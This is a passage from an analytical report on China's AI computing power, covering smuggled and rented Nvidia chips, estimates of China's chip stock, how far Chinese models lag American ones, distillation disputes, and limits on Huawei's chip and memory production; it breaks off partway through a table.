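The Megaspeed affair is the most prominent case. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's own inspections found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The US government began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*). Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Those facts are established, but the claim that the missing chips went to China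 is still an allegation, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. The Information reported that a network including Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips into China, but Reuters couldn't verify this. Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, though he conceded that others had smuggled Nvidia chips (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). The US Justice Department and the Singapore police are still investigating the company.

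If The Information is right, that network alone moved more than twice as many chips as Epoch AI's April figure of 111,000 H100e for Megaspeed implies, and the median of 660,000 is probably too low.

Even the largest equipment gets past the export controls. Chinese loan documents from November list a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which can weigh over 1,500 kilograms, at a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed's former chief executive. Jensen Huang had said such racks were too big to smuggle. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted the rack, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, traced it to a Malaysian customer who had legally received it as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

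Smuggled chips may also provide less usable compute than their H100e count implies, because Nvidia doesn't service them and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can keep large clusters of them running.

### Rented capacity abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100e abroad, more than they get from any other source. Much of it is in South-East Asia, and the largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. The estimate also allows for Tencent and Alibaba projects in the region, data centres in America and Europe, and unreported capacity. Zakaria calls it the least certain of his four estimates.

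The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives a lower share than ChinaTalk, whose numbers imply that remote access already supplies 36 percent of China's compute. Without new limits, that share could reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to IFP figures that Business Standard takes from Nikkei Asia. If China has 1.8 million H100e at home, a quarter of the total means about 600,000 abroad, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The stock inside China has grown since that estimate, so IFP's share for the end of 2026 probably implies somewhat more than 600,000 abroad.

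Malaysia offers a rough check. Industry sources cited in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Those 700 megawatts could run about 480,000 H100e with only H100s, or about 850,000 with only GB200s. Some of that capacity must serve ordinary websites and business software, so the AI compute is smaller. Malaysia could plausibly hold several hundred thousand H100e for Chinese users, which is consistent with either estimate.

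ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between China and the data centre. That reason is weak, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the same building, and a developer can send the training text in advance. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

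The November 2026 rule, which requires a licence for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than about 750 H100s, threatens this source of compute more than any other. After the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Malaysian government has told operators that use advanced chips to comply with the rule. A201, a Malaysian data centre, is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers for a large Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report summarised in Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Even $100 million of servers would hold the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s, so the project would need a licence.

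### Chinese-made chips

Chinese designers have supplied chips equivalent to about 904,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). Huawei supplied about 700,000 H100e of that, with 600,000 Ascend 910B and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is next with about 470,000 chips, but these are weak and total only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin have each supplied between 25,000 and 45,000 H100e, and at least seven smaller companies have together shipped more than 200,000 chips.

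The number of Chinese-made chips is better documented than the number of smuggled ones, since many Chinese chipmakers publish reports or plan to sell shares. Their performance in practice is less certain, because few outsiders have measured how well Huawei's hardware and software work together on large jobs. 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips probably does less work than the same amount of Nvidia's.

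### Setting the totals side by side

| What the estimate counts | Million H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips (Epoch AI) | about 1.2 | |
| The same plus diverted chips (Epoch AI) | about 1.9 | |
| All chips inside China (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 | |
| Chips inside China and rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |
| Chips needed for China's AI workloads (ChinaTalk) | 2.8 | 1.9–5.6 |
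| OpenAI alone, December 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Five largest American developers, December 2025 (Epoch AI) | 6.13 | |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk have similar estimates of how many chips are inside China. Epoch AI also estimates that about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, but its count of chip owners gives Chinese companies only about half that share. By the two groups' figures, the 1.2 million H100e from legal and domestic sources is about 6 percent of the world total, and adding diverted chips brings the share to 9 percent, so smuggling probably explains most of the difference.

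A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, mentioned by another ChinaTalk reader, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, slightly below both estimates. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 800,000.

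Nick Corvino, who wrote the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, reached 2.8 million without counting chips. He estimated what China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance cameras and other services need, and found that running them takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously. He assumed that inference chips are busy 55 percent of the time, which raises the number to 431,000, and added about 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

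558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

Corvino and Zakaria didn't compare their numbers until both had finished, but Corvino warns that they could both be wrong in ways that cancel out. The 20 percent figure comes from conversations and published guesses. Using 10 percent gives 5.6 million and using 30 percent gives 1.9 million, so the estimate could have matched almost any plausible chip count.

The last step also seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs, and the 20 percent allows for idle training chips again. On average, only about 271,000 H100e are in use in his model, and dividing that by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million.

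Corvino may also err in the opposite direction, by allowing too little compute for inference. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites an official who said Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. Corvino's figure for casual chatbot users implies that one H100e handles about 12.5 million tokens an hour. At that speed, that volume would require about 470,000 H100e, twice what he allows for all inference. For business customers he uses a much slower 0.8 million tokens an hour, which would require over 7 million H100e, far more than China has.

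The two totals also cover different things. Corvino describes his 20 percent as a share of the chips China has bought, while Zakaria's total includes a million H100e that Chinese companies only rent. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million, so the agreement between the two totals is weak evidence for 2.8 million. The chip count, with its wide range, is the better guide because its parts rest on separate evidence and two of them are fairly well documented.

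On that count, all the computing power China could use at the end of 2025 was about 1.6 times what OpenAI alone used, and less than half of what the five largest American developers used together. The chips inside China roughly equalled OpenAI's. China's total has to cover every developer in the country as well as shopping sites, video apps, state surveillance and the armed forces, so the largest Chinese developer must have had far less than OpenAI. OpenAI planned a steep increase for 2026, while the rules on renting computing power have just tightened for Chinese companies.

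### How compute is divided inside China

Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers leave out Chinese companies, and its *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers only ownership. The division inside China therefore has to be pieced together from orders and reported projects. These point to the large internet platforms, which have access to every main source of chips:

- ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are among the customers whose orders led Huawei to expect $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026.
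- The same three companies received official exceptions in 2026 from Beijing's restrictions on buying American chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.
- They are also the companies behind the overseas projects that ChinaTalk names, with ByteDance's in Johor the largest.

Alibaba and Baidu also design their own chips. All of these companies can pay for compute with revenue from advertising, online shopping or games, much as Google and Meta do.

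Start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai have fewer options because they mostly rent computing power and depend on what cloud companies will offer them. Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips in July 2026 to train Kimi K4, a model much larger than its predecessor, according to a report by The Information (cited in Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwells. This is one person's research, and it doesn't settle whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad, which US law treated very differently before the November rule.

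Unlike Moonshot, DeepSeek has worked closely with Huawei. It runs its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027. If that works, DeepSeek will depend less on foreign chips than most of its rivals, but it will compete with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for Huawei's output.

Every Chinese developer may have little compute for training. Corvino's model divides about 128,000 H100e of training chips among five large developers (ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent), ten middle-sized ones, five state or military users, and makers of image, video and self-driving models. The total is about a ninth of what Anthropic alone used for all purposes at the end of 2025. Corvino assumed these groups, so they can't show how much any one company has.

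Nobody has published comparable figures for two dates on how compute is divided among Chinese developers, so it is harder to tell than in the United States whether it is becoming more concentrated. Chinese developers certainly have less revenue to spend on more chips. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so a start-up can't easily pull ahead by selling its models. Large platforms probably hold most of the compute, but this hasn't yet let them dominate the market. American businesses, for example, spend more on the open models of Moonshot, a start-up, than on those of any platform.

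The November rule could give the platforms an advantage over start-ups. ByteDance has the most rented capacity to lose, but the exception for recommender systems protects part of it, and the company can move other work to Huawei chips in China. A start-up that trains models on rented Blackwells has no such exception, and would have to find another supplier or wait for its cloud company to get a licence.

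## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI models?

The controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with fewer chips, but they have had little visible effect on the models those developers had released by the autumn of 2026. The clearest warnings of delay concern models due in 2027.

A developer short of chips might release its models late, or on time but weaker. It might also run fewer experiments between releases, or have too little compute to serve everyone who wants to use the finished model. Outsiders can see release dates and test scores, but they rarely learn about experiments a developer never ran or customers it turned away. A shortage probably affects experiments and customers first, because final training runs take only a small part of a developer's compute.

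Measuring the effect would also require knowing how Chinese models would have developed if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China since 2022. American developers might well be ahead even without the controls, because they have far more money. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Rhodium Group that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did.

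Even so, money can't explain the whole difference. If half of Alibaba's budget went on servers, at the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case it would buy

(53 ÷ 3 × 0.5) ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 500,000 H100e a year.

That is more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the foreign chips Chinese companies have legally bought since 2020. Spending also depends partly on the controls, since a company can't buy chips that no one is allowed to sell it.

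### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and they trailed state-of-the-art closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three in October 2025, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

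The US government's own tests show Chinese models further behind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, ran the tests. CAISI uses models' right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then looks for the American model with the same ability. It applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and to a Z.ai model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

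Other analysts start from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that gives heavy weight to coding and agent tasks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) tracks how much earlier a closed model reached each open model's score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) does the same for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two different indexes. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimates the gap for cybersecurity alone. The table compares their results.

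| Model | Released | Test | Months behind | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI's benchmarks | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
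| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | summer 2026 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6–7 | Barry |

One reason for the spread is that developers can practise for public tests. On three school mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it didn't pick them for their results. It rated GPT-5.5 higher overall by 460 points, on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has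 an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

How close Chinese models appear to American ones also depends on which tasks are tested. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for its Kimi K3 model, 24 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested cybersecurity or long documents. Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in a ranking by the evaluator Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the race had changed overnight. According to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his analysis "China has caught up in frontier AI".

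Government testers looked at cybersecurity a week later. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 was also asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and it never managed to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

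Some of the smallest published gaps are given as percentages rather than lengths of time. Stanford University's AI Index put Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that only three of the top fifteen models on that benchmark were Chinese. When several models score near the top of a test, a few points can reflect a large difference in ability.

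The Artificial Analysis index shows how quickly such a gap can reopen. In data up to 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That eighteen-point gap reflects both new models from American developers and changes Artificial Analysis made to its tests in between. The same November article, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. That estimate is shaky, partly because the article treats Barry's cybersecurity figure as a general one.

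All the gaps in the table look backwards, to the date when an American model first had the same score. The time a Chinese developer needs to reach today's best American model is usually longer. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, around March 2027, eleven months later. Epoch AI's four-month gap has a similar catch. The average difference was 8 points, and the top score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so at that rate closing the gap would take

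8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The lag was only four months because the top American score had just risen nearly eight points between mid-November 2025 and early March 2026, according to Epoch AI's model scores.

Chinese models' lag in general capability was fairly put at four to eight months in the spring and summer of 2026. CAISI's figures are the better guide to tasks that developers haven't prepared their models for. The smaller gaps better reflect everyday programming, where Chinese models have become useful to paying customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's business, and that this was never true of DeepSeek's celebrated R1.

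None of these estimates isolates the effect of the controls, and neither does the trend over time. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag of open models shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. On Epoch AI's measure, the lag widened slightly from October 2025. Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's preliminary Epoch scores put it exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, although many people took it for a leap.

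### Smaller training runs

Chinese developers train their models with much less compute than leading US developers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V3, released in late 2024, took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴. Most of the leading Chinese models released between them fall in the same narrow range. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Even GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵.

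The final training runs were small enough to fit comfortably within China's supply of chips. Training Kimi K2.5 needed roughly 2,100 to 5,000 H100s running for 90 days at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, while China had access to something like 2.8 million H100e. OpenAI, which was not short of chips, used about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The modest size of the Chinese runs may therefore have been a choice about cost rather than a result of the controls. A chip shortage would have more effect on how many experiments a developer ran beforehand and how large a model it was willing to attempt.

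The November rule could make even the final training run difficult. On the 750 H100s that need no licence, a run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take nine to twenty months, and Moonshot's newer models are much larger.

### Late releases

The most direct evidence of delay comes from unnamed sources in a Reuters report, which The Business Times published in late November as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows the company's operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects this six-month interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up the loss. In that case, K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027.

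That forecast depends on a complete cut-off, which BIS could avert by granting licences. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to Reuters' sources. But a large European cluster would also need a licence. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

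The November rule is unlikely to have caused Z.ai's delay in releasing GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. The company had planned to release it in November, and the rule took effect only on the 19th of that month. One of the two people who described the delay blamed it partly on American companies' defences against distillation, but also said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. The first sign of a shortage of computing power may therefore be a smaller model rather than a gap between releases.

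Executives have said less in public. Tencent and Alibaba told investors in November that they expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the company was training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips it designed itself. These statements are about chip supply, and neither company estimated any lost time.

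Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the mood as "worried" and said the chip rules and the measures against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Chen's online post about the "darkest hour" of Chinese AI models circulated widely before it disappeared. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, saw little effect on businesses that build products on AI models, because few of them train their own models and those that do don't need the most powerful chips.

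The new restrictions will affect some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the broadcaster VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware.

### Chips or distillation?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Many developers distil their own models to make smaller versions, and some sell tools for doing so. The dispute is about Chinese developers distilling American models without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model. The developer can have it write training examples, extract its step-by-step reasoning, use it to clean existing data,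 or have it grade the answers of the model in training.

Early in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. It alleged that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said that it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

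Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect most of their evidence. But the alleged quantities are large enough to matter. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. CNAS concludes that each of the three companies would have extracted more than that "by orders of magnitude", which is an overstatement because a third of Lambert's range is 8 to 21 times the R1 figure.

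CNAS also argues that distillation saves Chinese developers compute, because the American model does the work of writing the data. That saving is probably small. At the slower of the two speeds ChinaTalk assumes for Chinese models, 0.8 million tokens an hour for each H100e, 400 billion tokens would take

400 billion ÷ 0.8 million = 500,000 hours,

or about 57 H100s running for a year. Twelve times as many exchanges would still need only about 700. A frontier model may use several times more computation for each token, but the total would remain tiny beside China's stock. What a developer gains is the quality of the data, which it couldn't match with its own weaker model on any number of chips.

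How much distillation improves the finished model is unknown. As CNAS explains, measuring the effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the companies has what they would need to do that. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles. This pattern fits distillation, but it also fits developers concentrating on skills that customers pay for.

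Kimi K3's poor showing on cybersecurity raises the same difficulty. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. That is plausible, because safeguards on the public versions of American models block many cybersecurity requests, leaving less to copy. Moonshot may equally have put little effort into hacking skills. In his April testimony, Chan said that American companies should block these distillation campaigns, but that distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese researchers have published real innovations.

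Chan's comments to VOA suggest that the two pressures take effect at different times. Defences against distillation act sooner because they affect post-training, when a developer refines an existing model, often for an intermediate release. Limits on compute act later, on the large pre-training runs that produce a new flagship. If so, slower updates in late 2026 would be mainly due to OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences, and only a late or undersized flagship in 2027 would be good evidence that limited compute was the cause. GLM-5.5 does not fit this division neatly, because it is a flagship and one source attributes its delay partly to the defences.

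Defences against distillation may not hold. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers better?

Many observers think the controls have partly backfired by forcing Chinese developers to do more with less. DW (2026) describes companies that turned to cheap open models built on "good enough" technology because they couldn't get the best chips. Chan gives the technical details:

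- Chinese developers lean heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of a model's parameters for each token.
- DeepSeek devised a form of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, that takes less computation and memory. Moonshot developed another.
- Alibaba and Moonshot store parameters as 4-bit numbers, a technique called quantization, which shrinks a model at some risk to its quality.

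There is some evidence that this work succeeded. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out two weeks apart in the summer of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that each took just under 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. The margins of error overlap, and OpenAI was giving gpt-oss away while keeping its best models closed, so this isn't a fair comparison. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers get at least as much capability from a given amount of training compute as American developers do.

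But efficient methods spread to other developers. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's attention design, and American developers and chipmakers are also pursuing 4-bit formats. If a published technique halves the compute a task needs, a developer with ten times as many chips can use it too and keep its tenfold advantage. Efficient methods developed because chips were scarce therefore help Chinese developers most in the months before others copy them, and in markets where a cheap model is good enough.

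Low prices are an uncertain sign of efficiency. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek was cheaper on five, and the results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The comparison used the prices customers pay, which may reflect competition as well as efficiency. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence describes a Chinese market with thin margins and a brutal price war, where the industry may not make a profit until 2030.

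Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most frequently cited case, but it fits the argument badly. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and the American models it competes with may be smaller. According to scaling01, the head of the coding company Cursor has indicated that recent Claude Opus and GPT models are close in size to Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. scaling01 also finds that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models. Mowshowitz thinks its practical performance may be about what one would expect for its size. If so, Moonshot caught up partly by building a bigger model, which takes more compute.

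Much of that compute was probably American. Reuters' source said that Moonshot rents its training compute and gives priority to overseas providers, and Will DePue's unconfirmed research suggests that it used controlled Blackwell chips for its latest model. A model trained that way shows that, until November 2026, the controls still let a determined start-up get enough restricted chips, but not that Chinese developers can manage without them. For Chan, the "real benchmark" from now on is how well Chinese models perform when developers train them entirely on domestic chips.

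## What limits Chinese AI chip production?

A shortage of memory is the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips in 2026. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, can probably get more logic dies than it can equip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its chips are also weak, because its foundry, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that these two limits will hold Huawei's 2026 output to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

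### Logic dies

Huawei designs the Ascend chip, and SMIC makes its logic dies on 7 nm-class processes. Because export controls keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints each fine layer in several passes. Every extra pass adds cost and makes defects more likely.

SMIC's newest process, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner found in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026) that this matches the density of TSMC's N6 process, but it is only half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. TechInsights identified N+3 in a Huawei phone chip in December 2025 (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025), and one of its analysts expected "significant yield challenges", according to 3DTested.

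Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls steeply as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's phone chips, at 137 square millimetres, come out usable. With the same density of defects, the yield of a larger die is

0.70^(area ÷ 137).

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the formula gives each an 18 percent chance of working. The new Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, each with a 35 percent chance. These estimates depend on the assumed 70 percent, but the difference between them is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for its newer chip.

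Huawei could use large dies before because TSMC made many of them. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through a front company, in breach of US controls, and obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. The report projected that this stock would run out by the middle of 2026.

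SMIC is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that turning a fresh wafer into a finished, packaged Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with about three for similar TSMC processes. At that pace, a wafer started in May 2026 would not become a finished chip until January 2027.

### Memory

Huawei has relied on foreign HBM, most of which it got just before the door closed. BIS announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In that gap Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, by Patel and colleagues' count. With earlier shipments and other suppliers, China built up 13 million stacks. A 910C uses eight, so the stockpile was enough for

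13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of it and expects the last of it to go into chips made in 2026.

The main Chinese replacement supplier is CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. It planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation, by the end of 2026, although only 20 to 30 percent of what it makes is usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, the market leader. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A smaller company, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it produces anything. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concluded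 in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

CXMT can make plenty of ordinary memory. Its three factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis expected it to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. Those wafers take about five months to become finished AI chips, so much of the increase in chip output will come only in 2027. Profit may also discourage CXMT from making more HBM. Its gross margin on its main business was nearly 85 percent in the first half of 2026, and it discards most of its HBM output, so each wafer it moves to HBM means giving up very profitable sales.

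Buyers have turned to the grey market, where HBM typically costs several times as much as it does outside China. Huawei's indicated price for the Ascend 950DT, its top chip, rose 20 to 50 percent in two months to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The price of the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

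Huawei has also responded to the shortage of fast memory by using it in only one of the two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950DT, meant for writing answers, gets the fast memory. The 950PR, meant for reading prompts, has memory that moves data at half the speed of the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is close to LPDDR, a cheap type that CXMT makes in quantity, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design and doesn't say who makes it.

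### Packaging

China is comparatively strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have sent work to JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging among the technologies that China has severely limited access to. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) instead singles out lithography equipment and memory.

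Packaging failures make the memory shortage worse. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of 910C packages work. Each failure can waste two good dies and eight stacks of HBM, Huawei's scarcest component, so at that rate Huawei could lose a fifth of the HBM it packages.

### How much Huawei makes

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, up from 507,000 in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, based on the total memory Huawei could get.

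| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese |
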